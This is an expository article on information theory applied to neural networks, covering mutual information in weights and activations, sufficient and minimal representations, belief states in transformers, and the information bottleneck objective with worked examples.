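# Information in neural network weights and information accessible in activations

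## Weights, activations and what "information" means for each

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples from a dataset and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. When training ends, the weights stop changing. The network passes each new input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A final stage, the output classifier, turns activations into an answer. It is usually a linear map that gives each possible answer a score, or logit, followed by softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities.

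A trained network holds information in two places, its weights and its activations. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes the weights as a representation of past data, the training set, and the activations as representations of future inputs. For a photo classifier, one can ask whether the weights contain the training pictures, or whether the activations in the last layer still contain the background of the picture being processed. Both are questions about information, but their answers can differ.

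### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Claude Shannon's information theory, from 1948, treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty in a variable a is its entropy,

H(a) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)),

where the sum runs over the values of a and the unit is the bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions one needs, on average, to pin a down. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right.

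The mutual information between a and b is the average amount by which knowing b lowers the entropy of a:

I(a;b) = H(a) − H(a|b).

*Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, illustrates mutual information with an example adapted here to a lamp. The lamp turns on if either of two fair coins, b and u, lands heads. It is on three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If b lands heads, the lamp is certainly on, so no uncertainty remains. If b lands tails, the lamp depends on u, so 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.50 bits, so the mutual information between b and the lamp is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. Seeing tails makes the lamp harder to predict than before, but mutual information averages over both outcomes, and on average an observation never increases uncertainty. Mutual information is also symmetric, is zero exactly when the two variables are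 independent, and assumes no limit on the decoder's ability.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/q(a)).

The KL divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, and is zero only if p and q are the same. If p is the fair coin and q is the coin that favours heads, the divergence is ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.19 bits, so the order matters. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of beliefs about a after seeing b from beliefs about a before seeing it. For the lamp, the divergence is 0.21 bits after tails and log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits after heads, and the mean is again 0.31 bits.

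One theorem about these quantities does a lot of work in what follows. Three variables form a Markov chain a → b → c when c depends on a only through b. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(a;c) ≤ I(a;b).

The information that b and c jointly carry about a can be written as either I(a;b) + I(a;c|b) or I(a;c) + I(a;b|c). The chain makes I(a;c|b) zero, and I(a;b|c) cannot be negative, so I(a;c) cannot exceed I(a;b). For example, if a fair bit is sent down a line that flips it one time in ten, about 0.53 bits arrive. If the result is sent down a second line of the same kind, the overall chance of a flip rises to 0.18, which leaves 0.32 bits. Xie, in lecture notes for a course at Duke University, puts the theorem this way: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." This is right for an ideal reasoner, but a decoder of limited skill can gain a good deal from processing,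 and the notion of usable information is meant to capture that gain.

### What the weights carry about the training set, and the activations about an input

Write D for the training set, w for the weights, x for a new input and z for the activations at some layer. Two chains describe the network:

D → w → outputs

x → z → answer

The training algorithm turns D into w, and afterwards D can affect the network's outputs only through w. With w constant, the network turns x into z and z into an answer. By the data processing inequality, the outputs cannot contain more information about the training set than the weights do, and the answer cannot contain more information about the input than the activations do. Many networks have skip connections, which carry an early layer's output past the layers after it. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto,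 2017) points out that single layers then need not form a chain, although whole blocks of layers still do. So z has to stand for everything the network passes forward at a given depth.

The information in the weights is I(w;D), the mutual information between the weights w and the dataset D, which requires treating both as random variables. Achille and Soatto do this by assuming that the dataset is a random draw from some source and that training adds randomness through the starting weights and the order of the steps. I(w;D) is highest when the weights memorise the whole dataset, and zero when they are constant or are noise independent of the data.

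How much information weights contain about the training data is different from how much they can store. For example, let D be three fair coin flips, with an entropy of 3 bits. A toy training algorithm that stores all three flips gives I(w;D) = 3 bits, and one that stores only the majority result gives 1 bit. One that ignores D and stores a fresh coin flip gives 0 bits, even though its single weight takes as much space as the majority result.

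The quantity for the activations is I(z;x). The weights are constant, the randomness comes from the choice of input, and the training set does not appear.

The distinction has some practical importance in data protection law. In 2024 the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns the texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, reply that this argument covers only the weights. They argue that a company that stores a model's activations is in effect storing what its users typed. Both positions could be correct, since one concerns I(w;D) and the other I(z;x).

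### Why Shannon information is awkward for a trained network

Both quantities are problematic once training is over. A trained network has one training set and one vector of weights, and those fixed weights have no entropy. I(w;D) describes a training procedure averaged over hypothetical datasets, so computing it requires the distribution of weights across all of them. It can be infinite if training is a deterministic map from real-valued data to real-valued weights.

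The trouble with activations is that z is a deterministic function of x, so I(x;z) is typically infinite when x is continuous. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this from the general definition of mutual information, which is the largest value that can be reached by dividing the range of each variable into cells and computing the information between the cells. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and z = x. With 1,024 equal cells, knowing the cell of x gives 10 bits about the cell of z. With about a million cells it gives 20 bits, and the number of bits grows without limit as the cells get smaller. The same argument works for any network that is continuous somewhere, provided its output is also a continuous variable. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that I(x;z) is infinite for many common activation functions (the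 simple nonlinear functions that each layer applies), including tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU.

Mutual information can be infinite for two representations even when one preserves less about the input than the other. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let z be its absolute value. The sign of x cannot be recovered from z, yet I(x;z) is infinite, just as it is for z = x.

Computers round real numbers, which makes the mutual information finite. *GILBO* (2018) calculates that converting a real number between −1 and 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number leaves 26 bits of mutual information, a value that reflects the number format more than anything the network has learned. Adding noise to the activations also gives a finite value, but that value depends on the noise. If z is Gaussian with variance 1, adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 gives 3.3 bits by the formula ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise).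 Noise of variance 0.0001 gives 6.6 bits for the same network and input. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) makes the general point that when the true value is infinite, an estimate of it reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

With discrete inputs, I(x;z) is no longer infinite, because H(z|x) = 0 and so I(x;z) = H(z). The finite value is not much more useful, because if no two inputs produce the same activations, then z determines x and I(x;z) = H(x), whatever else the network does. For a training set of 50,000 distinct, equally likely images, every layer that keeps them distinct has I(x;z) = log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, the same as the raw image. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still list both failures, the infinite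 value and the constant one, as normal for deterministic networks.

Language models are a clear example of the constant case. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They treat the squared distance between the two activation vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own power series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the distance zero, and a gradient descent step cannot map a region with volume into a set with none.

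They also looked for counterexamples. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token activations in any model they tried. The threshold for calling two vectors identical was a distance of 0.000001, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. However, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but it found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

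So for such a model I(x;z) = H(x) at every layer, both at random initialisation, before it can do anything useful, and after training. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure what training achieved. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the probabilities the model assigns to possible responses, which also identify the prompt under the same conditions.

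### The shape-and-colour network

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these points easier to keep apart. Its input x consists of two independent fair bits, the shape s and the colour c, each equal to +1 or −1. Its task is to name the shape. It has one layer with two activations,

z₁ = w₁·s and z₂ = w₂·c,

and its logit is simply z₁. The answer is +1 if the logit is positive and −1 otherwise, and the probability it gives to +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−z₁)). With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the four possible inputs go through as follows.

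| Shape s | Colour c | z₁ | z₂ | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The four inputs give four different pairs (z₁, z₂), so H(x|z) = 0 and I(x;z) = 2 bits. The task needs only the shape, which accounts for one of them, I(z;s) = 1 bit. The other is colour, I(z;c) = 1 bit, which the activations keep in full even though it doesn't affect the logit. The layer is sufficient for the task, meaning that it keeps everything the input reveals about the shape.

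Training this network shows how much I(w;D) and I(z;x) can differ. The network gives the correct shape a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w₁)), so the loss on every example is log(1 + e^(−w₁)). This loss does not depend on w₂, so plain gradient descent never moves w₂ from its random starting value, and w₂ contains no information about the training set. Yet z₂ = w₂·c carries one bit about every new input. Now suppose that whoever labels the data first tosses a coin to decide which shape gets the label +1. After enough training, the sign of w₁ matches the outcome of the toss, and I(w;D) = 1 bit, however many examples D contains. The activations carry 2 bits about the input, while the weights carry 1 bit about the training data, namely the outcome of the toss.

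Suppose the output classifier is changed slightly, so that the logit is z₁ + 0.001·z₂. The logit now takes four values, 2.003, 1.997, −1.997 and −2.003, so someone who reads it precisely enough can recover the colour, but the answer for every input is the same as before. The result of Hu and colleagues therefore does not imply that a language model's behaviour responds noticeably to every detail of its prompt.

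The claim that a network "has" some piece of information may mean only that the information is present, meaning that its mutual information with the activations is above zero. In this sense, colour is present in the activations of the shape-and-colour network, and the whole prompt is present in the activations of a language model.

The claim may instead mean that someone can decode the information, which depends on the decoder as well as the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their method, which assumes access to the activations at every position in a layer, works from left to right, testing candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. It recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. An earlier gradient-based method ran for more than an hour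 and a half on average and recovered nothing. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction: the activations fix a single correct answer, and the difficulty lies in computing it. Colour in the small network is very easy to decode, because an observer who knows the sign of w₂ only needs to look at the sign of z₂.

Or the claim may mean that the network uses the information. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets affects where its owner walks. Achille and colleagues write of surplus information in activations that "the trained classifier has no access to it", and they define an effective information that excludes it. In the shape-and-colour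 network, one can test directly whether the network uses information by changing an activation and checking whether the answer changes. Reversing the sign of z₁ flips the answer, while reversing the sign of z₂, which carries everything the layer holds about colour, has no effect on it.

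## Sufficient and minimal representations

I(z;x) counts information about shape and colour alike, so it is a poor guide to how well a layer suits its task. Once a target is fixed, one can ask whether the layer keeps all the input's information about that target, and how much other information it keeps. Statisticians developed this idea about a century ago for summaries of data.

### Summaries that lose nothing

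A statistic is any function T(x) of the observed data x, such as an average. T is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if the distribution of the data given T(x) does not depend on θ. Someone estimating θ can then keep T(x) and discard the data. Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic around 1920.

A coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ is flipped ten times. Any sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1−θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, regardless of the order. If k = 3, there are 120 possible sequences, and given the count, each has probability 1/120 whatever θ is. The count therefore contains all the information the sequence has about θ. If the coin is fair, the sequence has an entropy of 10 bits, of which about 2.7 describe the count and 7.3 describe the order.

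The factorisation theorem gives a quick test. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x),

where θ appears only in the first. For discrete data the proof is short. If the split holds, the probability of x given T(x) is h(x) divided by the sum of h over all datasets with the same T, because g cancels. Conversely, p(x|θ) always equals p(T(x)|θ) · p(x|T(x), θ), and sufficiency removes θ from the second factor. For the coin, g is θᵏ(1−θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ and h is 1.

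The full sequence is sufficient too, and so is the count together with the result of the first flip, but both contain more information than is needed to estimate the bias. A statistic divides the possible datasets into cells, one for each of its values, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient statistic with the coarsest division. Equivalently, it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Two sequences can share a cell only if the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. For sequences with k and k′ heads, the ratio is (θ/(1−θ))ᵏ⁻ᵏ′, which is constant only if k = k′. The count is therefore minimal, and it divides the 1,024 sequences into 11 cells. A coarser statistic, such as whether there were more than five heads, loses information about the bias.

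### A target in place of the parameter

In classification, the target y takes the place of the statistician's parameter. Achille and Soatto call a representation z sufficient for y if I(z;y) = I(x;y), which means that someone who has z learns nothing more about y from x. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(z;x). This agrees with the older definition in terms of cells, because the coarsest sufficient statistic is also the one that retains the least information about x, as Shwartz-Ziv (2021) notes in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*.

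One minimal sufficient representation is q(x), the list of posterior probabilities p(y|x) for each possible value of y. Two photographs with posterior probabilities of 90% for "cat", 8% for "fox" and 2% for "dog" have the same q, however different they look.

q is sufficient because all inputs that share a value of q give y the same probabilities, so finding out which of them occurred doesn't change those probabilities. For minimality, let z be any sufficient representation. Since z comes from x alone, p(y|x,z) = p(y|x), and since z is sufficient, p(y|x,z) = p(y|z). So p(y|x) = p(y|z), which means z determines q. By the data processing inequality, I(q;x) ≤ I(z;x).

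Any invertible recoding of q is also minimal and sufficient, because it produces the same cells and mutual information does not depend on their labels. This means a representation can meet both conditions even when the network is badly calibrated. In the shape-and-colour network with w₁ = 2, the correct shape gets a probability of 0.88 when it should get 1, but the output still corresponds one-to-one with the true posterior, and so does z₁. The activation z₁ alone is therefore minimal and sufficient for shape, while the pair (z₁, z₂) is sufficient but not minimal.

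### When minimal means invariant

Much of what varies in a photograph, such as the lighting or the camera angle, is unrelated to what it shows. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable n that affects the input x and has I(y;n) = 0, where y is the label. Requiring only that n add no information about y once x is known, I(y;n|x) = 0, would be too weak, because if x determines y, every variable meets that condition, including y itself.

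A representation is invariant to n if I(z;n) = 0. The link between invariance and minimality is a theorem: for any nuisance n and any sufficient z computed from x,

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the information z carries about the input beyond what the target requires. The proof has four steps.

1. Both y and n can affect z only through x, so the data processing inequality gives I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
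2. The left side splits into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), so I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y|n).
3. Because y and n are independent, H(y|n) = H(y). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so H(y|z,n) ≤ H(y|z). Subtracting gives I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;y).
4. Sufficiency gives I(z;y) = I(x;y), and substituting it completes the bound.

So a network can become insensitive to nuisances that nobody has listed if it discards information about x while staying sufficient. But the bound is uninformative when I(z;x) is infinite, which is typical for deterministic networks with continuous inputs.

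For the converse, Achille and Soatto show that if y is discrete, one can always write x as a function of y and some nuisance n. For each label, they draw n uniformly between 0 and 1 and pass it through the inverse of the cumulative distribution of x given that label. This n gathers up everything in the input apart from the target. Since y and n together fix x, step 1 becomes an equality, and

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε, where ε = I(z;y|n) − I(x;y).

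The residual ε is at least zero by steps 3 and 4. It is at most H(y|x), because I(z;y|n) cannot exceed H(y). If the input determines the label, then H(y|x) = 0, so ε = 0. In that case, a sufficient representation is minimal exactly when it is invariant to every nuisance.

The shape-and-colour network meets this condition, with shape as the target and colour as the nuisance. The full layer has I(z;x) = 2 bits and the task needs 1, so the bound allows 1 bit about colour, which is what the layer carries. If noise reverses the sign of z₂ one time in ten, the layer carries 1.53 bits about the input and 0.53 about colour. Removing z₂ reduces these to 1 and 0. The bound fails for z₂ alone, which is not sufficient for shape because its 1 bit about the input is entirely about colour.

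With noisy labels, a sufficient representation cannot always be invariant to a nuisance. Suppose the label matches the shape whenever the colour is +1, and is a coin toss whenever the colour is −1. Both labels are equally common under either colour, so colour is still a nuisance by the definition. But the posterior q(x) is certain when the colour is +1 and uniform when it is −1, so it reveals the colour completely. Here I(x;y) is 0.5 bits and I(q;x) is 1.5 bits, and the difference is the full bit of colour. Every sufficient representation determines q, so it must retain that bit. Blur in a photograph can have the same effect, because it may carry no information about whether the animal is a cat but still change how confident a prediction should be. Achille and Soatto call a sufficient representation with the smallest possible I(z;n) "maximally insensitive", which allows for such cases. They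 also argue that H(y|x) is usually zero or small enough to ignore. That is reasonable for cleanly labelled pictures, but less so for the next word of a text, which the preceding words seldom determine.

### Dimension and the choice of target

The coin is an unusually simple example because one number summarises any quantity of flips. Fixed-size summaries like this exist for exponential families, whose distributions have the form h(x)·exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)). Multiplying the probabilities of independent draws adds up their T values, so the summary stays the same size however many draws there are. For a Gaussian, it consists of the sum and the sum of squares. For other distributions, the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample, as Shwartz-Ziv notes, citing a 1936 result by Koopman. The result needs some regularity conditions, including that the range of possible values does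 not depend on θ. For draws from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sorted list of values. The information bottleneck, an objective that allows some of the relevant information to be lost, was a response to the scarcity of fixed-size sufficient statistics.

A classifier with a fixed set of labels avoids the problem, at least in theory. With 1,000 classes, q(x) has 999 free numbers, however many pixels the picture has. The problem returns when the target is large, such as the rest of a document.

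A representation that carries few bits can still have many dimensions. In the small network, a hundred activations that all equal s carry 1 bit about the input, while the single number 2s + c, which takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, carries 2 bits. Achille and Soatto therefore minimise information rather than dimension. Since all invertible recodings of a representation carry the same information, they suggest choosing the one whose components are as independent of one another as possible.

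A more serious limitation is that sufficiency is always relative to a target. The activation z₁ is ideal for naming the shape but carries no information about the colour, since I(z₁;c) = 0. A representation sufficient for both targets needs both bits. A representation sufficient for every possible target must keep all inputs distinct, because x itself is one of the targets.

General-purpose models make this a practical problem. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models a picture and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations, on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Linear probes recovered almost every attribute they tried with near-ceiling accuracy, including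 the colours and number of background objects that no question mentioned. An object's position in the picture was harder to recover. Nearly all of this information is unnecessary for a yes-or-no answer. But the next message might ask about the background or request a caption, and Fedzechkina and colleagues consider what the target is for such a model an open question.

### Belief states

One natural candidate for y is the entire continuation of the text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state as a function of the past tokens that gives the same expectations about any feature of the future as the full past does. A belief state is therefore a sufficient statistic of the past for this y.

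Belief states are easiest to compute for a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The future depends on the past only through the current hidden state, so it is enough to track the probability of each state. Write these probabilities as a row vector η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries give the chance of moving from state i to state j while emitting token x. On seeing x, Bayes' rule gives

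η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by 0. If the observer sees 1 then 0 instead, the next token could be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 3/4 chance of being 1 in the second.

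"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" tests whether networks keep such distinctions by training small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so its belief states are points in a triangle, and together they form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional final residual stream reproduced this fractal. Shuffling which belief state went with which input made the predicted points collapse to the centre of the triangle.

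In Mess3, beliefs and next-token forecasts determine each other, so experiments on it cannot show which of the two a network represents. A second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, can separate them because many of its 36 belief states have identical forecasts. Distances between the network's representations of these states tracked the distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between forecasts. This geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers, which fits the theory, since the last layer has to represent only the forecast.

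The linear fit shows that the belief state is present and easy to decode, but does not show whether the representation is minimal. Many histories lead to the same belief, and a minimal representation would be identical for all of them. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a standard transformer almost surely represents each history differently.

Training on the next token can preserve information about the rest of the future because two histories with the same forecast now may need different forecasts later, and a network that had merged them would then make errors. This has been proved for recurrent networks, which carry their whole past in one state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead, so it need not keep all this information in its current state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect next-token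 predictor can feed its output classifier a representation that is not a belief state. The same holds for a model that predicts each of several future tokens separately, because separate predictions cannot distinguish two bits that always agree from two independent bits with the same individual probabilities.

Teoh and colleagues show that final activations that give the correct next-token probabilities are a belief state if, together with the next token, they also suffice to predict the next activations. One can then generate the whole future by repeatedly decoding a token and updating the state. Low prediction error alone does not guarantee that the activations are a belief state. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that even a predictor with ideal token probabilities can have activations that vary in directions the final linear map ignores, as z₂ does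 in the small network.

The update rule is also hard to implement in a transformer because it processes tokens in order, while attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, processes them in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how one-layer models trained on Mess3 represent beliefs despite this mismatch. Attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each past token, with a weight that decays exponentially with distance. The resulting sums form a different fractal from the true beliefs, and the rest of the layer transforms it into the belief geometry.

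Belief states also show that representations carrying the same information can differ greatly in dimension. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief over all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. Either version determines the other here, so both are sufficient. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations. With added noise that tied the processes together, separate beliefs were no longer sufficient, but networks still settled near 10 dimensions early in training. With heavier noise, they later used more. Each belief in these processes corresponds one-to-one with a forecast of the next token's components, so the experiment shows how networks arrange information but gives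 no further evidence that they carry information about the future beyond the next token.

Evidence from text that resembles ordinary writing is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the current direction moved around it over time. An estimate of the ideal belief about the current direction could be linearly decoded from a small transformer trained on the text, with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only about 0.08 comes from learning how they follow one another.

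In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models without further training. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, three-quarters of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These values somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because activations from sequences with only short-range structure also scored surprisingly high in most cases. Comparing the activations with the true next-token probabilities gives stronger evidence. In two of the four families of processes, the activations fit the belief states better than those probabilities could. Results were mixed in a third family, and no difference is possible in the fourth, Mess3.

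Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's output moved towards the forecast that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move the output towards that forecast. So the models use at least the part of the belief that bears on the next token. Whether the rest of it affects their later predictions is unresolved.

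## Training objectives that penalise retained information

A sufficient representation must keep every detail that improves predictions, even one that improves them by a thousandth of a bit and takes ten bits to store. The information bottleneck (IB) replaces this constraint with a weighted trade-off between I(z;y) and I(z;x).

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the information bottleneck as a way of compressing a signal x. One of its examples is speech, where a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave but contains all the words. The existing theory of lossy compression needed a distortion function, which scores how bad each error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. The bottleneck instead uses a second variable y, such as the transcript, and counts a detail of x as relevant if it carries information about y.

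Compression also has a statistical motive. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, cite a bound on how far an estimate of I(z;y) from n training examples can exceed the true value. For a given set of labels, the bound grows as K/√n, where K is the number of values z can take. They replace K with 2 to the power I(z;x), so reducing I(z;x) by one bit halves the bound. That replacement is a heuristic and the bound is a worst case, so the argument gives a reason to try compression but doesn't guarantee that it helps.

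### The Lagrangian in two conventions

The original objective is

min I(x;z) − β·I(z;y),

where the minimum runs over all random maps from x to z. At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best z is a constant. As β grows, information about the target becomes more valuable, and in the limit of infinite β the representation has to keep all of it.

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, write the objective as

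min H(y|z) + β·I(z;x).

Since I(z;y) = H(y) − H(y|z) and H(y) is constant, this objective has the same solutions as the original, with 1/β in place of β. A large β therefore means little compression in the original and strong compression in this one. Both conventions are still in use. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), for example, puts β on the prediction term. Below, β multiplies the penalty on I(z;x).

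In this convention, the objective yields the minimal sufficient statistic as β approaches zero from above. At exactly zero, every sufficient representation minimises the objective, including a copy of the input. A small positive β selects the sufficient representation with the smallest I(z;x). For example, when shape is the target, the shape-and-colour network can retain colour without penalty at β = 0, but not when β is positive.

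| What z keeps | Bits of uncertainty left about shape | Bits about the input | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0 | 2 | 2β |
| Shape only | 0 | 1 | β |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any β between 0 and 1, keeping only the shape is best. Above 1, it is better to keep nothing.

With noisy data, the best representation may be a random function of the input. Achille and Soatto mention the case of guessing a bit y from a noisy copy x. Suppose the copy is wrong one time in ten, and β = 0.55. Keeping x gives a loss of 0.47 + 0.55 = 1.02, and discarding it gives a loss of 1. Randomly flipping x one time in ten keeps 0.53 bits of information about x and leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about y. The loss is then 0.68 + 0.55 × 0.53 ≈ 0.97, lower than for either deterministic option.

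### The exact solution and its cost

Tishby and colleagues showed that any optimal z satisfies three equations at once:

p(z|x) = p(z)/Z(x) · exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β),

p(z) = Σ p(x)·p(z|x), summed over x,

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x)·p(x|z), summed over x.

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The top equation tends to assign an input to values of z that are common and that give a distribution over y similar to the input's own. The KL divergence serves as the distortion function, but it follows from the derivation and doesn't have to be chosen. The equations can be solved by starting from a guess and updating each distribution in turn. Tishby and colleagues proved that this procedure converges, although different starting points can lead to different solutions.

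The method needs the joint distribution p(x,y) and a table with a row for every possible input. Black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10²³⁶. A table of only the training pictures would have no entry for a new one. Exact solutions also exist when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, but most problems that call for a neural network don't meet that condition.

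### What cross-entropy rewards

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|z), where q(y|z) is the probability that the output classifier gives to the correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, split it into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(y|z) + average KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)).

The entropy falls when the layer carries more information about the label, and the KL term falls when the output classifier uses that information better. In the shape-and-colour network with w₁ = 2, z₁ determines the shape, so the entropy term is zero. The whole loss of 0.18 bits comes from the KL term, because the output is less confident than it should be.

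I(z;x) appears in neither part. Cross-entropy rewards sufficiency, at least for information the output classifier can decode, and does not penalise anything else the layer retains. It is the β = 0 case of the bottleneck, so the small network could retain colour without increasing its loss. Gradient descent or the architecture might still remove surplus information, but researchers dispute whether they do. The methods below penalise it explicitly by adding a term for the activations. One can also add a term for the weights.

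### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues made the objective trainable by gradient descent in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). Their encoder network maps each input x to a distribution p(z|x). H(y|z) and I(z;x) are hard to compute because they depend on p(y|z) and p(z), which both require a sum over all inputs. The variational method replaces p(y|z) and p(z) with simpler distributions, which gives bounds on H(y|z) and I(z;x) instead of their exact values.

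For the prediction term, the substitute is the output classifier q(y|z). The KL term in the split above is never negative, so

H(y|z) ≤ average of −log q(y|z).

For the compression term, the substitute is a fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of p(z|x) from p(z). Measuring from r(z) instead gives

average KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(z;x) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(z;x).

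The left-hand side is called the rate. Adding the two bounds gives a loss that is never below the true objective:

average of −log q(y|z) + β · average KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

One obstacle remains, because z is a random draw and gradients cannot pass through a draw. The solution, known as the reparameterisation trick, is to draw noise ε from a standard Gaussian and set z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε. The randomness now comes from outside the network, and z is a smooth function of μ and σ. Training repeats these steps:

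1. Take a batch of inputs x with labels y.
2. Run the encoder to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of z.
3. Draw ε and compute z = μ + σ·ε.
4. Run the output classifier on z and compute −ln q(y|z).
5. Add β times ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the components of z. This is the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, in nats.
6. Average over the batch, and move the weights of both networks a small step down the gradient.

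The noise also removes the problem of infinite mutual information, since z is no longer a deterministic function of x.

The original experiments are now ten years old and used small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same architecture without it. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, gave 1.34%. Alemi and colleagues did not claim that their result was a record. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where z could no longer carry the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

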